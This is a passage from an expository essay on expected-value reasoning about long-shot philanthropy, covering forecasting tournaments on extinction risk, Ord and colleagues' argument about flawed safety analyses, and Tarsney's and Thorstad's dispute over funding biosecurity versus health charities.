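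When the foundation multiplies independent guesses, the mean-to-median ratios in the table multiply too. If three guesses each span a factor of 1,000, the mean of their product is about 750 times its median. But if the three errors are perfectly correlated, perhaps because one optimist made all the guesses, the product spans a factor of a billion and its mean is 400 million times its median. The foundation would therefore also have to guess how strongly its errors are correlated.

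### Whether the higher average is right

A defender of expected value can accept all of this. If a project might save 100,000 lives, a funder that looks only at the median ignores a real possibility. If a funder backs a thousand independent projects like those in the first row of the table, about 18 will probably fall in the top 1 in 56. The average result should be near nine times the median, so judging each project by its median would undervalue the portfolio.

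That defence doesn't apply to the last row, because no funder will ever back 6.7 billion projects. Even if expected value is the right guide for a single choice, the funder needs accurate probabilities for the top 6.7-billionth of the distribution, and nobody who writes down a 90% range has thought about that part of it. Those probabilities come from the shape of the bell curve instead. If the curve stopped at its 99.9th percentile, the ratio of mean to median would fall from 400 million to about 280,000, yet hardly anyone could say which curve better described their beliefs.

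The width of the range is almost as hard to judge. Widening it from a factor of a million to a factor of ten million multiplies the mean by 24.

Critics also find it suspicious that a project can look better because its backers know less about it. If the foundation in the last row could learn the truth, its estimate would stay the same on average but would fall in more than 99.9% of cases.

Karnofsky's advice to scale down noisy estimates seems to imply the opposite, that more uncertainty should lower the expected value. Both results are correct because they concern different kinds of uncertainty, and donors to speculative causes face plenty of both. Uncertainty about the estimate's accuracy lowers the expected value, while uncertainty about how good projects can be raises it. In the logarithmic version of his method, where true values and errors each have a standard deviation of one power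 of ten, an estimate of a million units has an expected value of about 3,800 after scaling. If the standard deviation of the errors is three powers of ten, the expected value falls to 43. If the standard deviation of the true values is also three powers of ten, it rises to about 150 million, 150 times the original estimate.

The higher average is a sensible correction when the range spans a factor of ten or a hundred, but when it spans a factor of a billion, the result depends mostly on which probability curve someone chose.

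### When the unit decides the answer

Suppose a donor thinks project A is equally likely to be worth 1,000 times as much as project B or a thousandth as much. Measured in units of B, the expected value of A is

½ × 1,000 + ½ × 0.001 ≈ 500

Suppose A is equally likely to be worth 1,000 times as much as B or a thousandth as much. The expected value of A is then about 500 in units of B. But the expected value of B is also about 500 in units of A, so a donor who compares expected values will fund whichever one she didn't use as the unit.

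This is a version of the two-envelope problem. In the original puzzle, one envelope contains twice as much money as the other, and a person picks one at random. The other envelope seems equally likely to hold double or half as much, which averages to 1.25 times the amount in hand, so swapping always looks profitable. By the same reasoning, the person should then swap back.

The mistake is to average ratios without asking how large the unit is in each case. At least three different situations fit what the donor believes about A and B:

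| Lives saved | If A is worth 1,000 times B | If A is worth a thousandth of B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is the same in both cases | A 10,000, B 10 | A 0.01, B 10 | A 5,000, B 10 |
| A is the same in both cases | A 10, B 0.01 | A 10, B 10,000 | A 10, B 5,000 |
| The worse project is the same in both cases | A 10,000, B 10 | A 10, B 10,000 | A 5,005, B 5,005 |

The best fix is to state both values in a common unit, such as lives, and average them. This usually works when only the facts are uncertain. If A is speculative research and B distributes mosquito nets, the donor knows much more about B, and the first row is closest to the truth.

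It works less well when the donor is unsure how much something matters. Suppose B relieves human pain and A relieves the pain of chickens. One view is that people know human pain from their own experience, so its value should stay fixed while the value of chicken pain varies. But a donor might be unsure how much any pain matters, and believe that the theories that give chickens little weight also give human lives some special additional worth. Then the value of helping humans varies too. No observation shows which value to hold fixed, and the choice can determine where the money goes.

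Another proposal is to replace the ordinary average with the geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. The geometric mean of 1,000 and 0.001 is 1, so A and B are equal in either unit. But this abandons expected value. For a lognormal guess, the geometric mean is the median. If a long shot has any chance of achieving nothing, its geometric mean is zero.

A donor torn between moral theories can also rescale them so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same in every theory. A and B then tie again. But this gives a theory on which very little is at stake as much influence as one on which everything is at stake. Adding a third project can also change the scales and reverse the ranking of the first two. Each of these fixes removes the contradiction by adding an assumption.

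### How people put numbers on rare disasters

These calculations assume that people have stable probabilities to report. The largest test of that assumption for extreme risks was a forecasting tournament that ran from June to October 2022. Its participants were specialists and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%.

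Months of debate barely narrowed the gap between experts and superforecasters, even though participants were paid for persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views because events would not soon show them to be wrong. The experts may not have been typical of their fields, since about 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

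The question's wording made a much larger difference than the sixfold disagreement. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up survey, it showed people from the same sample examples of probabilities, such as the lifetime chance of dying from lightning (about one in 300,000), then asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median answer was one in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000. For extinction caused by artificial intelligence (AI), the median fell from 2% to one in 30 million.

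This experiment changed both the examples and the format, so we can't tell which mattered more. Very unlikely examples probably pull answers down, and a blank percentage may discourage answers below 1%. An employee of the institute said that experts and superforecasters would probably be less susceptible, because most of the experts already had considered opinions and superforecasters are used to working with odds. That is plausible, but an effect a thousand times weaker would still change estimates by a factor of 750. In 2025 the institute still listed better methods for low-probability forecasts among its forthcoming work.

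The usual way to decide whose numbers to trust is to compare forecasts with events. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found almost no difference in accuracy between experts and superforecasters. Both groups had underestimated AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule of predicting no change. Their short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views about long-run risk, so it helps little in choosing between 6% and 1%.

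Later surveys have asked about catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from mid-2026, reports that the median expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 at 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly. In September the institute began collecting forecasts from leading AI models as well. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports a median of 6% from the models for the same outcome, compared with 2% from the experts when no pace of progress was assumed. The four models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. These forecasts are fairly close together, but they are not independent, because the models learned from human writing.

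*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) warned that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk because feedback is slow and good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) adds that even an accurate forecast may not help anyone decide. Harford retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the demand for computing power but didn't ask what kind of machine would supply it.

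A foundation has the same problem with a figure like 6%. It needs to know how much its grant would change the risk, and none of these surveys included that question. The change is likely to be one in many thousands or millions, and the survey of graduates suggests that answers are least stable for probabilities that small.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

When a tiny probability comes from a scientific calculation, the calculation may contain a mistake. Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano told a conference the probability was below 10⁻⁴⁰. It's hard to believe that any human argument is that reliable.

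Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turn this doubt into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

A safety report can supply only P(X if A), the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose that figure is one in a billion, but the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the overall probability, making it about 1,000 times the report's figure. Lowering the report's figure further would hardly change the total.

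The chance that the argument is flawed is probably higher than one in 1,000. Ord and his co-authors cite an analysis suggesting that between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers would be retracted if all journals were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also discuss a safety analysis of an earlier accelerator, at Brookhaven in the United States, which put the risk below two in a billion per year. That argument took around 30 steps, so an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one mistake. It did turn out to have a gap, because it relied on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although observers could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Nobody fixed this until the accelerator had been running for five years.

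An estimate of one in a billion can rise much further than it can fall, so the chance that a flaw means the risk is lower than the report claims does little to offset the chance that it means the risk is higher. Ord and colleagues deny that their argument would forbid everything that can't be proven safe, such as dropping a pencil. They reply that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. They also apply the formula to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that their reasoning is wrong and the report's figure should stand, the overall probability is still about one in 10 million, or 100 times the report's figure.

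The weak point is P(X if not A), the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. If that chance is one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the total is only two in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what this number should be. Their argument shows that an estimate like 10⁻⁴⁰ deserves no trust, but the minimum probability they propose is also a guess. Independent safety arguments can lower that minimum, because they would all have to fail together.

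The same formula applies to hoped-for benefits, where doubt about a model can change very low estimates far more than high ones. If a model gives a grant a 10% chance of success and the funder is only half sure of the model, the probability is still at least 5%. But even a small credence in a more optimistic model can raise a very low estimate enormously, as it did for the foundation with two conflicting models. Doubt about models therefore tends to favour long shots, at least where the funder can describe how they might succeed.

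### Break-even values, ranges and further evidence

A funder still has to choose. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that when doing nothing is one of the options, people have to work with rough probabilities drawn from expert judgement. But they can check whether the imprecision in those probabilities affects the decision.

The simplest test is to work backwards. Suppose a foundation could spend $9 million on mosquito nets, which would save about 2,000 lives at GiveWell's 2018 estimate of $4,500 per life, or on research with a probability p of saving N lives. The research has the higher expected value if p × N is above 2,000. The foundation's advisers agree only that p is between one in a million and one in 1,000.

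| Lives saved if the research succeeds | Break-even probability | Higher expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 500 | Nets, throughout the range |
| 100 million | 1 in 50,000 | Depends on p |
| 10 billion | 1 in 5 million | Research, throughout the range |

In the first and last rows, the advisers can stop arguing about p. In the middle row, their disagreement narrows to whether p is greater than one in 50,000. The test is less useful for astronomical stakes. If success would save 10¹⁸ lives, the break-even probability is one in 500 trillion, and no adviser can tell whether the true probability is higher or lower.

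Ord and colleagues do a similar calculation for the Large Hadron Collider. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of destroying a world of 6.5 billion people must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought assuming such a low chance without further argument would be overly bold. The conclusion depends on the limit of 1,000 deaths, which they chose only as an illustration, but readers can easily redo the calculation with another limit.

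If N is also uncertain, the foundation can report a range for the product. Suppose it is 90% sure that p lies between one in a million and one in 1,000, and 90% sure that N lies between 1 million and 100 million. Multiplying the two low ends gives 1 life, and multiplying the two high ends gives 100,000. That range is too wide, because p and N are unlikely to both be at their extremes if they are independent. If both also follow lognormal distributions, the 90% range for the product is about 5 to 20,000 lives, with a median of about 320 and a mean of about 7,600.

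The research therefore has nearly four times the expected value of the nets, but there is a 77% chance that a fully informed estimate would put its value below theirs. It comes out ahead on average only because of the most optimistic quarter of the possibilities, which the mean alone doesn't show.

A foundation may also be able to learn more before it decides. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a line of research is sound, in which case the grant would save 30,000 lives, and a 90% chance that it's worthless. The expected value of funding the research is 3,000 lives, against 2,000 for the nets. If a study could first show whether the research was sound, the foundation would save 30,000 lives in 10% of cases and 2,000 in the rest, an average of 4,800. The study would therefore be worth up to 1,800 lives, nearly as many as the whole grant would save if it went to nets.

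Real studies are less reliable. If sound research passes a preliminary trial 90% of the time and worthless research passes 30% of the time, the trial is worth about 980 lives. If the pass rates are 60% and 40%, the trial is worth nothing, because the foundation would fund the research whatever the result. Even after a failure, the research would be worth about 2,070 lives in expectation.

The value of a conclusive study hardly depends on the size of the possible benefit. If the research has a one in 1,000 chance of saving 3 million lives, its expected value is again 3,000 lives, and learning whether it would succeed is worth 1,998 lives instead of 1,800. In both cases, the study mainly keeps the foundation from giving up 2,000 lives for nothing. A foundation that favours a long shot can therefore often justify paying for evidence without first settling how large the benefit would be.

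But the evidence has to be obtainable, and nobody can run a trial of preventing a catastrophe decades from now. Ord and colleagues suggest testing a model of rare disasters by checking its predictions for smaller, more common ones, and Harford sees the same advantage in forecasts of lesser harms from AI. A model that badly misjudges accidents that kill a thousand people deserves little trust about those that would kill a billion, though success with the smaller accidents would not prove that the larger ones follow the same pattern.

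## One case under every view: spending to reduce the risk of human extinction

Donors who want to do as much good as possible already face a choice between paying for medicines that reliably save children's lives and paying for long-shot work that makes human extinction slightly less likely. Tarsney estimates the benefit of the second option at about four lives per dollar, using figures he considers conservative.

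### The estimate and its break-even point

Tarsney starts with a 1% chance of extinction this century, the superforecasters' median in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament. He assumes that a tenth of this risk comes from biotechnology, for example from an engineered pandemic. For the cost of reducing it he relies on Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, who supposed that $250 billion of spending would cut the biological risk by 1%. If every dollar is equally useful, each one lowers the probability of extinction by

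0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 / 250 billion = 4 × 10⁻¹⁷

The other factor is the number of future lives extinction would prevent. Bostrom's low figure is 10¹⁶, based on a billion people living on Earth for the next billion years, each for a century. With ten billion people, the figure is 10¹⁷. Multiplying that by 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ gives Tarsney's four lives per dollar. Bostrom's high figure, for a civilisation of digital minds spread across the reachable universe, is 10⁵².

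The safe bet is much easier to price. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) puts the average cost of saving a life in 2022–2024 at $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for seasonal malaria medicine, $4,500 for vaccination incentives and $5,500 for mosquito nets. So $3,500 buys either one life or a 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ chance of preventing extinction. The two are equal in expected value if extinction would prevent

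1 / (1.4 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 7 × 10¹² lives

The break-even point is seven trillion lives, about 70 times the number of people who have ever lived. The price of the safe bet matters less than one might expect. GiveWell estimates that vitamin A programmes cost between $1,000 and $8,500 per life saved, depending on location, so the break-even point ranges only from about 25 trillion lives at the lowest cost to about 3 trillion at the highest.

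The comparison also assumes that a future life counts as much as a life saved now. Someone who sees no value in creating happy people would count only the eight billion people already alive, and would value the biosecurity gift at about a thousandth of a life.

### Risks in later centuries

Preventing extinction this century doesn't guarantee a billion more years, because humanity could still die out in a later century. Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that estimates like Bostrom's leave out this later risk. If the risk of extinction in every later century is r, humanity can expect to last about 1/r more centuries. With ten billion lives per century, the expected number of future lives is about 10¹⁰/r.

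| Later risk per century | Expected future lives | Expected lives saved by $3,500 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 0.006 |
| 1% | 10¹² | 0.14 |
| 0.14% | 7 × 10¹² | 1 |
| 0.1% | 10¹³ | 1.4 |

At 1% the health charity is seven times better, and at 0.1% the biosecurity gift is slightly better. With Bostrom's population of one billion instead of ten billion, the health charity would be better at 0.1% too.

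Many people who worry about extinction think the present risk is far above 1%, but Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* shows that a higher risk may not strengthen their case. Suppose the risk is the same in every century, including this one. If it is 6%, the figure the tournament's experts gave for this century, then cutting this century's risk by a given fraction is six times as likely to prevent extinction as it would be at 1%, but the future it protects is only a sixth as long. The two effects cancel, so $3,500 still saves 0.14 lives. Under these assumptions, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth exactly f times the value of one century, whatever the risk is.

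Thorstad also recalculates the results of Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who used three models of how often biological catastrophes happen and concluded that biosecurity probably costs between ten cents and tens of dollars per year of life saved. Thorstad allows for other causes of extinction and assumes that spending today reduces only this century's risk. With a total risk of 1% per century, the cost per year of life saved is still $13 to $50 under one model, but $1,800 to $150,000 under the other two. The best health programmes cost about $100 per year of life saved.

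The population may also shrink. Birth rates are below two children per woman in most rich countries and falling elsewhere. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which current trends lead to only 20 to 30 billion further births, even if no catastrophe occurs. With 30 billion future lives, the biosecurity gift would save about 0.004 lives, or one for every $830,000. Thorstad doubts that groups with large families will reverse the decline, since fertility is falling even in the groups where it is highest. Thorstad also doubts that technology will reverse it by making children easier to raise, since washing machines and shorter working hours have not stopped it so far.

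These corrections are most effective against estimates that assume humanity stays on Earth. If people filled the Milky Way, with 10²⁵ lives per century, a constant 1% risk of extinction per century would still leave 10²⁷ expected lives. Thorstad calls it generous to assume such a population from the start, because settling the galaxy would take a very long time and humanity would have to survive until then.

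### The time of perils

The usual reply is that the risk won't stay constant. According to the *time of perils* hypothesis, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity is in unusual danger because its technology has outgrown its wisdom, but it will be much safer if it survives the next few centuries. If this is right, humanity could face high risk now and still have a long future.

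Thorstad gives a formula for this case. Let the risk be r for N centuries, including this one, and s in every century after that. Let v be the value of a century. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v × (1 − s)/s

The first term is the gain during the dangerous period and never exceeds f × v. The result depends almost entirely on the second term, which is the gain during the safe period.

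For Tarsney's programme, f is 0.001 (1% of a tenth of the risk) and v is ten billion lives. The next table shows how low the later risk s must be for the biosecurity gift to match the health charity.

| Risk per century during the dangerous period | It lasts 2 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 720 | 1 in 840 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 20% | 1 in 43 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 1.7 million |

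Believing that the risk of extinction is high today strengthens the case for biosecurity only if a safe period will follow soon. If the risk stays at 20% per century for 50 centuries, humanity will almost certainly not survive to reach that period.

Thorstad examines three reasons to expect that humanity will become safe and finds none of them strong enough. One is that humanity will grow wiser, for instance by uniting. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so extinction would matter at most 20 times as much to a world government as it does to each of theirs now. Another is that people will settle other planets. That would protect them from asteroids and volcanoes, but Toby Ord estimates the risk from natural causes this century at one in 10,000 and the total risk at one in six. A Mars colony would do little to stop a hostile artificial intelligence or a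 determined group with an engineered virus.

Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As societies get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that in Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from consumption, whereas most of the risks people fear come from new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a machine that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. The model also assumes that societies divide their resources in the best way, but they tend to neglect risks that fall mostly on other countries and later generations.

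### A small credence in a long future

These objections give good reasons to doubt that the risk will fall. But an expected-value maximiser doesn't need to believe that it will. Suppose a donor is 99.9% confident that the risk will stay at 1% per century, but gives 0.1% credence to the future with 10¹⁷ lives. The expected number of future lives is then

0.999 × 10¹² + 0.001 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 1.01 × 10¹⁴

and the $3,500 gift saves about 14 lives in expectation. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility the donor considers 999 times less likely. The biosecurity gift stays ahead as long as this credence is above about one in 16,000.

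Tarsney thinks it would be overconfident to give the time of perils hypothesis a probability below 0.1%. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise argues that Thorstad's conclusion requires near certainty that humanity will never reduce the risk to almost nothing. Another reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, quotes Nick Beckstead's view that assigning a very low probability to surviving for a billion years would be as overconfident as assigning a very high one.

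The second reply is that even a constant risk might be lower than people assume. The economist Nicholas Stern put the risk at 0.1% a year, and Yew-Kwang Ng thinks that is at least ten times too high. If both views are equally credible, the average expected number of future lives comes mostly from Ng's, because a lower risk allows a much longer future. But at ten billion lives per century, that average is only about 5.5 × 10¹¹, a thirteenth of what the biosecurity gift needs, so ordinary disagreement about a constant risk isn't enough to justify the gift.

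People can argue about a 0.1% credence using evidence about technology, politics and birth rates. If the imagined future is as large as Bostrom's 10⁵² lives, however, a credence of one in 10³⁹ would justify the gift, and no evidence about human society could show whether one's credence should be above or below that. Tarsney himself points out that even a one in 10¹⁸ credence in such a future makes survival worth 10³⁴ lives.

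*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reaches a similar result when it considers whether to pause science because of the dangers it creates. By the superforecasters' estimates, a pause is worthwhile only if the future is worth at least about 19,000 years of life for the current population, while by the experts' estimates 95 years is enough. But a one-in-a-trillion chance of settling the galaxy is worth at least a million such years, so including it makes a pause worthwhile by either group's estimates.

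### The mugger in the pub

Critics see this as a more respectable version of the original mugging. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour makes the charge through a dialogue set in a present-day pub, where a stranger asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. The stranger says that a secret organisation is about to release a disease that will end humanity. He adds that the brewery also runs a vaccine laboratory, which needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill and finish the only cure.

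This Pascal gives the first claim a one-in-a-billion chance of being true and, if it is, gives the second a one-in-a-million chance. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation. Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of going extinct later anyway. The mugger divides the ten lives by 100 and replies that a tenth of a life is still a lot for £2, and Pascal buys the pint.

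A 99% probability of extinction over ten million centuries implies a constant risk of less than one in two million per century, so it is less pessimistic than it sounds. Thorstad's argument would have given Pascal a stronger reason to refuse. If each century has a billion lives and a 1% risk of extinction, the expected future contains 10¹¹ lives, and buying the pint saves an expected one ten-thousandth of a life. At £20,000 per life, Pascal should refuse and give his £2 to a health charity. But if he gives 0.1% credence to the full 10¹⁶ lives, the same small credence that justified the biosecurity gift, the price falls to about £200 per life and he should buy the pint.

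A defender can say that the evidence differs between the two cases. Engineered viruses are a known danger and laboratories can work on defences, while nobody has any reason to believe the stranger's story about the electricity bill. This difference is a good reason to give the story a credence far below one in 10¹⁵, but Pascal must still pay if he can't justify a low enough number.

Balfour's mugger then warns Pascal that he will face the same kind of mugging in every choice he makes, because each could affect the future of humanity. If he drives to the shop near the embassies, he might hit a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies with an equally far-fetched story about the other shop, whose bright orange packaging might put some future leader in a dangerous mood. The mugger answers, much as Yudkowsky did, that the two risks are unlikely to be exactly equal. In a similar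 example from Tarsney, any of us might be carrying a new, deadly virus without symptoms, so maximizing expected value might require us to avoid restaurants and wear full protective equipment to work.

### The verdicts compared

The table applies each view to the donor who has $3,500 and gives the 10¹⁷ future a 0.1% chance. The chance of preventing extinction is still 1.4 × 10⁻¹³, so the chance of preventing it and so securing that future is 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶. The last column shows the invented number that each verdict depends on.

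| View | Further assumption | Verdict | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | None | Biosecurity, by 14 lives to 1 | A credence in the vast future below 1 in 16,000 |
| Scaling down | A typical $3,500 gift saves 0.01 lives, give or take a factor of 10; the estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 1,000 | Health, by 1 life to 0.2 | An error of only a factor of 10, which gives biosecurity 1.4 lives |
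| Bounded utility | The exponential formula with c = 10¹⁴ lives | Health, by a factor of 6 or 7 | A value of c above about 6 × 10¹⁵ |
| Ignoring small probabilities | Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, applied to the gift's chance of securing the vast future | Health | A gift of more than $12,500 |
| Ranges, under maximality | A credence in the vast future between 0 and 0.1% | Either | A lowest credence above 1 in 16,000, which requires biosecurity |
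| Ranges, under the worst-case rule | The same range | Health | The same change |
| Dominance and constrained permissivism | Background uncertainty, R, of a billion lives | Either | An R above about 7 × 10¹⁵ lives, which requires biosecurity |

The row for scaling down uses the logarithmic version of Karnofsky's method, with an invented prior. A wider prior for speculative gifts would also reverse the verdict.

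Here it makes no difference whether the limit on utility applies to the gift's effect or to everything that will ever happen, because the future will probably contain far fewer than 10¹⁴ lives.

The threshold for small probabilities would count a gift of $12,500 but not one of $3,500, which is odd because every dollar does the same amount of good. Cutting off the best and worst 0.01% of outcomes would count the smaller gift too. The vast future has a probability of about 0.1% whether or not the donor gives, so most of that probability remains after the cut, and the slight increase from the gift counts in full.

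With the same range of credences, a rule that weights the best and worst cases would favour biosecurity unless it gave the worst case a weight above about 0.94. The range should arguably also include some chance that the money does harm, as asteroid research might. That would strengthen the case for health under the worst-case rule but would not change the result under maximality.

For dominance, Tarsney uses more favourable numbers than the table. He would give humanity at least a one in 100 chance of realising most of its potential if it survives this century, which raises the gift's chance of securing a vast future to 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵. Biosecurity then dominates if R is above about 7 × 10¹⁴ lives. His lower limit for R, which includes the uncertain welfare of past animals, isn't quite high enough, but he thinks a careful analysis would very probably favour biosecurity. He doesn't think dominance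 would require paying for the protective equipment, because it costs too much for such a tiny reduction in risk.

His main reason for optimism is Benjamin Todd's 2017 suggestion that $100 billion could lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, which would make each dollar 2,500 times as effective as in the first estimate. A $3,500 gift would then save about 2.8 people alive today, in expectation, without counting future lives. In that case neither the limit on utility nor Monton's threshold would favour the health charity, and the donor could ignore the arguments about birth rates and the time of perils. Tarsney says that published estimates of how much money can reduce the risk are hard to find, and that they probably involve even more guesswork than estimates of the risk itself.
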